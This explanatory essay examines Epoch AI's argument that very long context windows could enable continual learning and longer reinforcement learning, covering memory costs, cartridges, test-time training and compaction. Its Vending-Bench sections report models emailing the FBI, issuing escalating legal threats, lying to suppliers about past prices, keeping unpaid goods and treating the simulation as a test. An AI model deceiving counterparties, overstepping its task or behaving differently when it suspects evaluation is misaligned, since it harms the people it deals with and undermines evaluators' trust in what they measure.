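# Epoch AI on the potential implications of long-context inference

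## What does the post argue, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

"The huge potential implications of long-context inference" is an essay about how much material a language model can work with at one time, and what might follow if that amount became thousands of times larger. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which reads text and writes a continuation. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain wrote the essay. They are senior researchers at Epoch AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022 that tracks the progress of AI. Epoch AI published the essay in its weekly newsletter in late August or September 2025.

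Ho and Denain start with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, which could take in 1 million tokens at once. A token is the unit of text, image or audio that a language model reads and writes. An English word is about 1.33 tokens, so a million tokens is roughly ten copies of the first Harry Potter book. Ho and Denain then ask what would happen if a model could take in 10 billion tokens, or roughly a hundred thousand copies, and hardware and algorithms made this usable in practice.

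The essay appears in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's newsletter of signed posts. Epoch describes the posts as "more opinionated" than its formal reports and papers, and says it does not necessarily endorse them as an organisation. This essay is one of what Epoch calls the newsletter's "speculative forays". It contains some rough calculations in its notes and a growth trend from Epoch's own data, but no experiment or formal model.

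### Weights and context

A language model stores information in its weights and its context window. The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set by training, which takes months and enormous amounts of text. Once a company deploys the model, it normally doesn't change the weights. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the user's request, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Its contents are lost when the session ends, unless other software saves them and puts them back next time.

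A model can still improve at a task by using material in its context window, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a warehouse has its own way of coding parts, and a prompt gives three examples: a blue valve is 4B, a red valve is 3R, and a green pump is 5G. Asked for the code of a yellow pump, a good model will infer that the code is the number of letters in the colour followed by its initial, and answer 6Y. This rule was not in its training data, so in a new session without the examples, the model can't interpret 6Y. The essay is largely about what would happen if the context held several months of work instead of three examples.

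### Why length costs so much

Attention is the standard way for a model to relate one token to the others. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a key, which works like a label; a value, which is the content filed under that label; and a query, which works like a search request. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token, which gives each earlier token a score. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, averages the values weighted by those shares, and passes the result on. When the model processes "it" in the sentence "the cat left the mat because it was hungry", a large share should go to "cat". The model repeats this process many times, in parallel copies called heads and in successive layers.

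The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when later tokens arrive, so the model computes them once, stores them in the key-value (KV) cache, and reads them from there to process each new token.

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla set out the resulting costs in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The number of arithmetic operations for one token is approximately

2*N* + 2(*d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ) × heads × layers × *n*

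where *N* is the number of weights in use, *d*ₖ and *d*ᵥ are the lengths of the key and value lists, and *n* is the number of tokens in the context. The first part is the same however long the context is. The second grows in step with *n*, so one more token costs more in a long context than in a short one. Reading a whole prompt means paying this for each token in turn, and since the first token has one token to consult, the second has two and so on, the number of look-ups is 1 + 2 + … + *n*, or about *n*²/2. A prompt ten times as long needs a hundred times the attention work. Going from 1 million tokens to 10 billion multiplies the length by ten thousand and the attention work by a hundred million.

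Inference has two stages, and longer contexts make each harder in a different way. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and fills the KV cache. It can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the limit is usually how fast the chips can calculate. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. The chips must fetch the weights and the entire cache from memory for each token, so the limit is usually how fast data can move. A company can serve hundreds of users together and fetch the weights once for all of them, but the chips must fetch each user's cache separately.

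The cache also has to fit in memory. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model that already compresses its cache, Epoch AI puts the cache for 8,000 tokens at 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the cache exceeds the model's 500 gigabytes of weights at about 14 million tokens, and a context of 10 billion tokens would need 350 terabytes. The rack of 72 Nvidia chips in the same analysis has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so one user's context would fill 26 racks. The essay's opening condition, that suitable hardware and algorithms exist, is therefore hard to meet.

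Very long contexts are feasible because computation grows with the square of context length only under full attention, in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Developers can reduce this computation in several ways. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with a fixed number of recent ones. Hybrid models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in only one layer out of four, which cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter. In 2026 Epoch AI timed how long several commercial models took to begin an answer, a delay that consists mostly of prefill when prompts are very long. On the fitted curves, adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt lengthened the delay for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by 0.07 seconds at 100,000 tokens and by 0.22 seconds at a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 0.13 seconds at both lengths. The most likely explanation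 is that Claude relies much less on full attention, though response times alone cannot confirm how a model is built.

### The argument, step by step

The essay moves quickly between forecasts, suggestions and examples. Its main line comes out as follows:

1. To be truly useful in the economy, language models will probably need continual learning, the ability to go on acquiring knowledge after deployment. The lack of it is one of the biggest bottlenecks today.
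2. Part of the reason they lack it is that context windows are too short to hold much experience. A million tokens of screenshots covers about half an hour of computer work.
3. With far longer contexts, a model could learn from earlier examples and corrections that were still in front of it.
4. So long-context inference offers "an angle of attack" on continual learning.
5. Long-context inference also supports more reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and its developers adjust the weights towards the attempts that score well. Longer tasks need longer attempts, and longer checking of the results.
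6. Two bottlenecks stand in the way, slower research cycles and cost, but neither seems insurmountable.
7. Context windows have been growing about 30-fold a year, and models are getting better at using them. Even at a fraction of that pace, the effects could arrive soon.

Most of these steps are weaker than the title. Ho and Denain write that models will "likely" need continual learning and that short windows are "part of the issue", but they never write that a large enough context would solve the problem. They also attach two conditions. Somebody has to record the work in a form that a model can take in, and the model has to make good use of that record, which models often fail to do well before the window is full. They credit Aman Sanger, of the coding-tool company Cursor, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with earlier versions of the idea.

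*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay from outside Epoch, supports the first step. It describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. The essay responds that human labour is valuable precisely because nobody has to set up such training for each small skill, and that most jobs involve many skills specific to one company. Epoch's own early results from a benchmark built on a complex board game, introduced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its employee standard on real tasks from its own work. This is less direct evidence,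 since a model can fall short of an employee for reasons unrelated to learning on the job.

Ho and Denain also describe long context and training as working together, rather than context replacing training. Step 5 is a case for more training, since reinforcement learning changes the weights. Reinforcement learning is their main suggestion for keeping a model coherent over a very long context, and long contexts would let reinforcement learning reach longer tasks. Each can advance a little at a time, but a stall in one would hold up the other. An earlier text, *100M Token Context Windows* (August 2024), comes closer to the view that context will replace training. In it, the start-up Magic announced new funding and models that could reason over 100 million tokens. The announcement says that models can learn through training or context, and that training dominates because contexts are short,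 which "ultra-long context could change".

Steps 1 to 5 also differ in kind from step 7. They are conditional claims that if very long contexts became practical, the consequences would be large. Step 7 is a forecast that long contexts will soon be practical, and it rests almost entirely on extending recent trends. Either the conditional or the forecast could be wrong while the other is right. For example, the forecast would be right but the conditional wrong if models with 100-million-token windows went on sale but learned very little from them.

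### Two meanings of continual learning

The scope of the claim in step 4 depends on what "continual learning" means. Some researchers use the term only when training on new data changes the model's weights. Ho and Denain say in a note that they use a broader definition that doesn't specify the mechanism, because they mainly care whether a model can keep acting on new information in its context.

The narrow definition makes step 4 false by definition, because a model with fixed weights would not count as having learned even if it spent six months in an accounts department, picked up all the firm's habits from its context and outperformed a human colleague. That seems an odd result if the worry is about economic usefulness, which is how Ho and Denain frame it. The broad definition avoids this problem, but it also means that a chatbot that rereads a file of notes about its user is already learning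 continually, in a small way. The interesting question is then how much a model can learn and how long it can retain it. Because the broad definition also counts weight updates and well-kept notes, Ho and Denain can argue that long contexts might be enough for continual learning, but they cannot easily argue that long contexts are necessary, and their phrase "angle of attack" does not claim this.

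The choice of words reflects a real disagreement about what context can do. *Prosaic Continual Learning* distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, which means doing more with less information or working out things nobody has supplied. Memories and documents provide the information, but on this view greater intelligence has to wait for the next generation of models, with new weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives both sides. Perhaps large windows, good retrieval and capable base models will be enough without any learning in the weights, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping. But in-context learning probably only recombines representations the model already has. The warehouse codes are an easy case by this standard, because the model could already count letters and pick out initials. A job that required a new way of seeing, as reading slides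 may for a novice, would be a harder test, and the broad definition doesn't guarantee that a model would pass it.

Some techniques, such as test-time training, do not fit on either side. In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it processes a long input, so it learns both from its context and in its weights. NVIDIA reports that one version, TTT-E2E, ran 35 times faster than full attention on 2 million tokens in a small model of 3 billion weights, because its time per token does not grow with input length. The technique technically meets the narrow definition, but whether it serves the definition's purpose depends on what happens to the updates afterwards. If the operator discards them at the end of the session, the model retains no more for the next session than a model that had only a context window.

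## Can a model learn a job from what is in its context window?

A model can learn a job from its context window only if enough experience fits there, which depends first on how fast work uses up tokens. In their Epoch AI essay, Ho and Denain make two estimates. In one, the model takes in a screen recording at two images per second and 250 tokens per image. At that rate of 500 tokens per second, a million tokens last 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. The other estimate counts only words. They assume that each day a person reads 30,000 tokens, about three academic papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. They round the total of 90,000 up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year.

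| Context window | Screen recording | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 10 billion tokens | 231 days, round the clock | 274 years |

Two corrections to the essay's figures would strengthen its argument. The essay describes the 231 days as "eight months", which assumes round-the-clock work. At eight hours a day, 10 billion tokens would cover 694 working days, or nearly three years. The yearly figure for text counts 360 days, and it would fall to 25 million tokens with 250 working days.

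A much bigger uncertainty is which estimate to use. An eight-hour day takes 14.4 million tokens as a recording and 100,000 as text, a 144-fold difference. If text is enough, windows about 35 times longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's would hold a year of work. If models need images of the screen, a year takes a few billion tokens. Two images a second seems wasteful when someone spends ten minutes on one page, but Ho and Denain acknowledge that 250 tokens per image may be too few for a screen full of text. A company can record what its accountant reads and writes, but not her thoughts, which make up two thirds of the text estimate. The estimate therefore suits a model that does the job itself and writes out its reasoning better than one that learns by watching people. If the reading alone were enough, 15 million tokens would last 500 days.

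Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is about as optimistic. In July 2025 he told the Big Technology Podcast that nothing in machine learning prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He said this would fill "many of the gaps" left by the lack of continual learning, though not all. By Ho and Denain's count, 100 million words is less than four years of reading and thinking. Sanger gave his earlier version of the idea in a discussion with Cursor's team, and Karpathy sketched his on X.

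In a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the code is already a written memory of the job. Amodei answered that, in that case, a model can get from its context everything a person would have had to learn at work. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start work. Few other occupations seem to have so complete a record. The example shows that context can replace months of learning when the necessary knowledge is written down, but most of the dispute is about jobs without such a record.

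### What a summary leaves out

Much of what people learn at work is tacit knowledge, which they gain by doing a job and would struggle to write down. Patel based an objection on this in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He asks the reader to imagine a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became. Patel thinks users who want to teach a language model are in the same position, since all they can do is improve the prompt.

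He also describes writing essays with a model. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and told the model they were bad. After that its suggestions could become good, but what it had learned about his taste was lost when the session ended. He had another problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which uses a process called compaction to replace a long working history with a short summary and continue from that. After compaction, it would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

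Both experiences fit Ho and Denain's argument fairly well. The model learned Patel's taste from corrections in its context, and it would have kept the reason for the optimisation if the whole session had still been there. The saxophone analogy is the real objection to learning from context, but it is imperfect because the next student gets only the teacher's notes, whereas a model with a very long context would have a record of every earlier attempt, including how it sounded and what the teacher said. It remains unclear from the analogy whether reading such a record can replace practice.

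The objection does apply to plans that rely on notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model that uses 500,000 tokens on a task and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about it. At ten tasks a day, the memories fill half of a million-token window in 50 days. A newer model then inherits them and compresses them further. Even before that second compression, the notes are only 1/500 as long as the work they summarize, and the model has to predict which details will matter later.

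Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with part of Patel's essay in a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do something similar for a model. Models need more examples than people and are worse at judging their own work, but he considers these differences of degree. He also thinks that something other than learning on the job limits models on most useful tasks.

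The forecasts differ accordingly. In June 2025, Patel put the chance at 50% that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In the 2026 interview, Amodei guessed that an AI that could match a video editor with six months' experience in the job was one to three years away.

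### Better ways to store experience

Ho and Denain accept that text summaries lose information, but argue that a window thousands of times larger would need much less summarising and that developers could use a lot of computation to improve what goes into it. For example, they suggest sleep-time compute, in which a model uses its idle time to work through material before anyone asks about it.

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems, each split into a context (the facts) and a question. During the idle period, the model received only the context and rewrote it, adding inferences that might be useful later. It then answered the question from the rewritten version. With this preparation, the model needed about a fifth as many tokens at answering time to reach the same accuracy, and more preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school-level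 problems and 18% on competition problems. When ten questions shared a context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming tokens cost ten times as much while a user is waiting.

Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the context. When the model could spend many tokens on its answer, it did slightly better on the school-level problems without preparation, perhaps because the added inferences were a distraction. These results are discouraging for on-the-job learning, where it's often unclear in advance which detail will matter. The contexts were also short word problems, and the output was still text. The experiment shows that thinking ahead can save time and money, but it didn't test whether a model can preserve know-how this way.

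Their other suggestion is to change the KV cache, the model's stored keys and values, instead of the text. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) asked whether a much smaller cache could serve the same purpose if they trained it instead of filling it by having the model read the text. They froze the model's weights, added a few thousand keys and values that corresponded to no words, and adjusted these numbers until the model behaved as if it had the full text in its context. They call the trained cache a cartridge.

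The obvious way to train a cartridge is to have the model predict the text word by word. This produced cartridges that reproduced the text perfectly with 107 times less memory, but made the model bad at answering other kinds of question. The method that worked, self-study, has two steps:

1. The model reads a chunk of the text and writes conversations in which it quizzes itself about it. Varied starting prompts push some of the questions towards the structure of the whole document.
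2. For each word of these conversations, the trainer compares two sets of predictions, one from the model with the text in its context and one from the model with only the cartridge. It then adjusts the cartridge to bring the second set closer to the first.

On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges matched ordinary in-context learning while using 38.6 times less memory on average, and one machine could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. In one test, a small Llama model with a context window of 128,000 tokens had to translate from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, using a 484,000-token textbook. With a cartridge of the whole book, the model scored 11 points higher on a measure of overlap with correct translations than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in its context.

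A 38.6-fold reduction in memory would matter a great deal at the lengths Ho and Denain have in mind. A 10-billion-token cache, which would need 350 terabytes at Kimi K2.6's rate, would shrink to about 9 terabytes and fit in a single rack of chips. That is a large extrapolation, since the tests stopped at 484,000 tokens and used models whose caches were less compressed to begin with. The method is also limited because the cartridge is trained to imitate what the model would do with the text in its context. If the model can't pick up a skill from a chunk of someone's working day, the cartridge has no skill to copy. Cartridges therefore reduce the memory needed to store experience, but do little to answer Patel's question about learning from it.

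### What the experiments show

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, including several of these approaches, on tasks that arrived in stages. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Two methods changed only text. GEPA rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds and drops entries in a playbook of notes. Four others trained the weights, and the remaining two were Cartridges and a form of test-time training that reset after every input.

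The experiment covered four kinds of change:

- **New subjects.** The tasks moved from using software tools to financial questions and then biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. ACE did the same less sharply. Cartridges were less sensitive to the switch but brought little improvement. Only SDFT, which trains the weights while holding the model close to its own earlier answers, finished at or above its starting score on all three.
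- **Changed facts.** The model had to learn facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Cartridges barely moved. Some of the edits were only changes of format, however, and in a cleaned version of the test, learning new facts no longer came at the expense of old ones.
- **Slow drift.** The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. Cartridges stayed at 55% to 58% on both past and future years, while both text methods got worse on future years.
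- **Consequences of the model's own actions.** In a copy of Gmail, each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, though this was with a larger model, Qwen-32B. By ten steps, success was close to zero.

The Gmail test is the most like a job, and it is encouraging that written notes helped there, though three steps in Gmail take only a few minutes. The text methods look poor on the other tests, but this is evidence against short, constantly edited instructions, in which new lessons can displace old ones. A model with a very long window could keep both, along with the experiences behind them, and the experiment never gave a model months of raw experience to read. Its cartridges were also only 2,048 tokens long, and the experimenters built a new one at each stage. The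 model was small and ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may matter a lot for using notes.

Keeping everything has a problem of its own, because old lessons can interfere with new ones even when nothing has gone missing. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed a prompt that contains several tasks in a row. Each task has its own hidden rule, a list of multipliers *w* that turns inputs into outputs, and the model has to infer the rule from examples. For a simplified attention layer, and in the simplest case, the error on task *t* that remains however many examples each task has is

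‖(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₜ)/*t* − *w*ₜ‖²

The layer answers as if the rule were the average of all the rules so far. If the first task was to triple a number and the second is to leave it unchanged, the layer doubles the number. Giving more examples of both tasks doesn't help.

They found something similar in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After one example, it judged whether a text was positive or negative with 93.4% accuracy. When one example of sorting news by topic followed, its accuracy on the first task fell to 47.2%. With 19 examples of each task, accuracy on the first fell from 92.2% to 53.6%. I expect these drops overstate the problem for a large model at work.

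The simplified layer pools the examples from every task, while full attention can give most of its weight to the examples that resemble the current question. Tasks within one job also tend to have more in common than these two did, and the theory predicts that similar earlier tasks reduce the error.

### Writing the context into the weights

Test-time training is a way to move experience from the context into the weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) describes TTT-E2E, the method whose speed on long inputs was discussed in the previous section. The model's attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. As the model processes the input, it predicts each next token, and after every 1,000 tokens it updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers to improve those predictions. Anything it retains from further back must be stored in the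 weights. To prepare the model for this, the developers originally train it to predict well after such updates.

With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E predicted the text of books slightly better than full attention did, and ran 2.7 times faster. But it found a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, against 99% for full attention. The model has direct access to only the last 8,000 tokens, which are 6% of the text, so it succeeded about as often as one would expect if it found the passkey only when it was among those tokens. Tandon and colleagues compare this kind of memory to that of a student who has forgotten the words of a first lecture but kept the intuition, which seems similar to tacit knowledge. Most jobs also require remembering exact details, such as account numbers, so a model of this kind would still need notes or a way to search its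 records.

What the model trains on also matters. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model first picks out the relevant passages, then trains only on those. The paper reports that this selection is a key part of making the approach work.

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method, SCoL, that makes the updates permanent. For each new passage, the model chooses up to ten of its 28 layers, and the system trains small additions to those layers on the passage and merges them in. Reinforcement learning trains the model to choose layers that let it absorb the new passage without losing earlier ones. In a test on a stream of 100 encyclopedia passages, the model answered 35.4% of questions correctly when asked just after the update on the relevant passage, but only 20.5% of questions on earlier passages at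 the end of the stream. SCoL forgot far less than an earlier method, which ended at 1.3%, but its final score was still below the 28.2% that the original model scored without ever seeing the passages.

SCoL did better on single long documents. It absorbed each document in pieces of 2,048 tokens, then answered questions about it from memory. It scored 42.3% on documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 38.0% for the same model with the document in its context. For documents twice as long, the scores were 37.0% and 35.5%, but the test included only 20 of them. Context may itself help with the forgetting. In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of the idea that a model that can infer its task from its context can confine its weight updates more closely to that task.

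## Would longer contexts allow more reinforcement learning?

A context window that holds months of work doesn't help much if the model loses track of what it's doing after a few days. In their Epoch AI essay, Ho and Denain illustrate this with Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. They suggest more reinforcement learning on long tasks, which they think long-context inference would support.

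### How models lose the thread

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep. The model had to find wholesalers, order by email, stock the machine through a helper program and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. A typical run used about 25 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.

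The failures usually began with a small error. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the model tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. A person would probably have tried again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

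Ho and Denain cite the benchmark as a case of models derailing well before their context windows are full. That is true but weak evidence about long contexts, because the test showed each model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up, while the models' windows held at least 100,000. The day sales stopped was also only weakly correlated with the day the 30,000 tokens filled up (0.17 across nine models). GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history, though with only five runs per setting. The clearer pattern is that a model misread its situation and then kept building on the mistake. Training could plausibly correct that, whereas a larger window might just preserve the mistake for longer.

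The best current models no longer fade in this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year, with suppliers that may cheat or go out of business, and provides better tools for notes and reminders. Each run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, and the top models keep working at a steady rate throughout. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* summary cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from weaker commercial skill. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth with $9,628, placed small orders and paid about 40% more for the same goods, although memory problems also hurt its performance.

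Selling to real customers is harder still. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models ran 15 real online businesses, which made 12 sales in total and all lost money. But the businesses ran for only 77 hours, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), so the result is weak evidence about whether models can stay coherent over months.

### Training on whole tasks

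Ho and Denain suggest using some end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model on an entire task. In the vending business, this could discourage the model from restocking too early even if nobody had thought to forbid it. As an example, they partly credit this kind of training for the success of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports. They expect long-context inference to help by allowing longer attempts, better checking of results, and better training environments.

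A rollout, which is an attempt at a task during training, normally has to end when the context window is full, even if the task is unfinished. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) made a rare comparison of two context lengths by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight Chinese model, to fix software bugs. With an 80,000-token window, reinforcement learning raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs, from 57.8% to 58.3%. With 160,000 tokens, the score rose from 59.5% to 64.0%. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the score rose by 2.2 points with the shorter window and 1.5 with the longer one. Longer rollouts can clearly help, but probably only when the tasks need the space.

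Checking an answer is easy when a program can test it, as it can for most software bugs. Checking a long report or a research project may require another model to read everything and reason about it at length. Ho and Denain point to OpenAI's "Universal Verifier", which they say helped improve GPT-5.

Vending-Bench 2 gives a better reason for careful checking than any in the essay. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Training on the final bank balance alone would reward both. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or the model's reasoning shows it invented the number. A checker therefore has to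 read the run as well as the result, but it may not need the whole run at once. In another case, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda and claimed a price of $1.00 only 13 steps later, which a checker with a fairly short context window could catch.

Ho and Denain describe the training of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, as an example of how developers could create practice environments. Its developers used existing connections to outside software, along with language models that generated synthetic tools, agents, tasks and transcripts, to produce post-training data. Ho and Denain expect that developers could extend this method to reinforcement learning tasks. They also mention AgentScaler, Tongyi Lab's pipeline for building environments for agents.

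The need for long contexts is less obvious here. GPT-4o could play a vending supplier with little more than some product data and the latest email, but a convincing simulation may require more. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper during its run, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customer complaints as test questions. A model trained in such a setting might learn how to behave in tests instead of how to run a business. Suppliers and customers with long, consistent histories might be harder to recognise as simulated, but the model playing them would need those histories in its context.

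### When success is rare

Ho and Denain argue that long tasks need more rollouts as well as longer ones, because success may be rare. Choosing a direction for AI research, for example, can take months to pay off. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 100, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last column assumes a million tokens per attempt:

| Rollouts | Chance of at least one success | Tokens |
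|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 16 million |
| 100 | 63% | 100 million |
| 300 | 95% | 300 million |

These figures are for a single problem, and training requires many problems. If the success rate were one in 1,000, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 3,000 rollouts, or 3 billion tokens.

A model often learns nothing from failures alone. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. When every attempt fails, the scores are equal and give no basis for adjusting the model. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) used groups of eight. At a success rate of 1%, about 8% of such groups would contain at least one success.

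Intermediate rewards let a model learn from many more rollouts. Suppose a task has ten equally difficult stages. A 1% chance of completing all ten means a 63% chance of completing each one, since 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. If developers can score each stage, most rollouts receive some reward, and training can start with the stages where the model fails.

They could also start some rollouts from a saved halfway point. The model would then finish 10% of the time, so 29 attempts of half a million tokens each would give a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 14.5 million tokens instead of 300 million, although the model would still have to learn the first half.

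Ho and Denain acknowledge in a note that intermediate rewards can help, but choosing them is difficult. In Vending-Bench, rewarding the model for each day's cash balance would discourage it from buying the stock it needs to make sales. In research it may be even harder to tell halfway through whether an idea is working.

### The wait for results

More computing power can allow more rollouts, but it can't always make them finish sooner. Ho and Denain quote Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who told the Latent Space podcast that experiments are much harder to iterate on when models take three hours to respond. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need the results of one set before they can choose the next. Brown called this "the strongest case for long timelines", that is, for expecting advanced AI to arrive later.

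At 50 tokens a second, a model takes 5.6 hours to write a million tokens, and in a week it writes about 30 million. Training adds to the delay because it proceeds in steps, and each step should use rollouts from the latest version of the model. Jiang and colleagues trained for 150 steps, which would take 35 days if each step had to wait for a million-token rollout, and nearly three years if each rollout took a week.

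Parallel runs would provide the 300 attempts in the earlier example without shortening any of them. Serving the model ten times as fast would cut the 35 days to three and a half. Faster serving works well for a simulation, where a day passes as quickly as the model can act. The original Vending-Bench simulated months of business in 5 to 10 hours. Faster serving helps much less when a task involves waiting for a real experiment.

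Developers can also avoid waiting for the slowest attempt. Li and colleagues trained a second model to predict how well an attempt would score, which let them use one attempt per problem instead of comparing a group. Like many others, their system also updates the model while other attempts are still running. But the longer an attempt takes, the more outdated the version of the model that started it becomes, which limits how much this helps.

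The simplest way around Brown's bottleneck would be for coherence learned on shorter tasks to carry over to longer ones. Vending-Bench 2 offers some indirect evidence that it does. One run would take two to three weeks at 50 tokens a second, so developers seem unlikely to have trained the leading models on many attempts of that length. If they didn't, those models stay coherent for far longer than any task they were trained on, and the bottleneck matters less than one would expect from the arithmetic.

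### Long tasks in short windows

Longer rollouts may not need longer windows. CompactionRL trains models using compaction, which tools such as Claude Code already use. The model continues from each summary and its last two exchanges with the software. Li and colleagues train it both to do the task and to write the summaries, and reward both based on the final result. With an 80,000-token window and up to three summaries, a rollout can reach about 320,000 tokens.

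A summary can matter as much as any other step. Scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% when only the model writing the summaries changed and the working model stayed the same. Assigning credit also becomes harder. A naive version of the method places the final reward at the end of every stretch of work, as if early decisions had come just before the finish. The corrected version multiplies the credit for each stretch by *λ*ᴺ, where *λ* is slightly below 1 and *N* is the number of tokens the model writes afterwards. GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% with the correction and 63.0% without it.

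That 66.4% was also higher than the 64.0% from ordinary training with a 160,000-token window. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, CompactionRL scored 26.2% and ordinary training scored 22.1%. The compacted runs could use twice as many tokens in total, but the model trained on the longer window still did worse when it was allowed the same three summaries. The advantage partly depends on continued compaction, since the CompactionRL model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 61.8% when it worked in a single long window.

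The method has already been used outside the laboratory, in training GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion weights. GLM-5.2 averaged $8,314 on Vending-Bench 2, more than Claude Opus 4.6, although many other things contributed to that score.

RECAP addresses a weakness in this approach. A single pass or fail at the end says little about whether a particular summary was any good. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the model's predictions after reading the summary with its predictions when it still has the history that the summary replaced. For each token of the work that follows, they measure

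KL(*p*(next token | summary) ‖ *p*(next token | original history))

where KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are, and is zero when they match. A lower total earns the summary a higher reward. Training also moves each later action towards what the model would have done with the original history, much as a cartridge learns to imitate a model that has the full text.

With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a 32,000-token window, this method beat training on the final result alone by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches. The advantage was larger with a 16,000-token window, where the model had to summarise more often.

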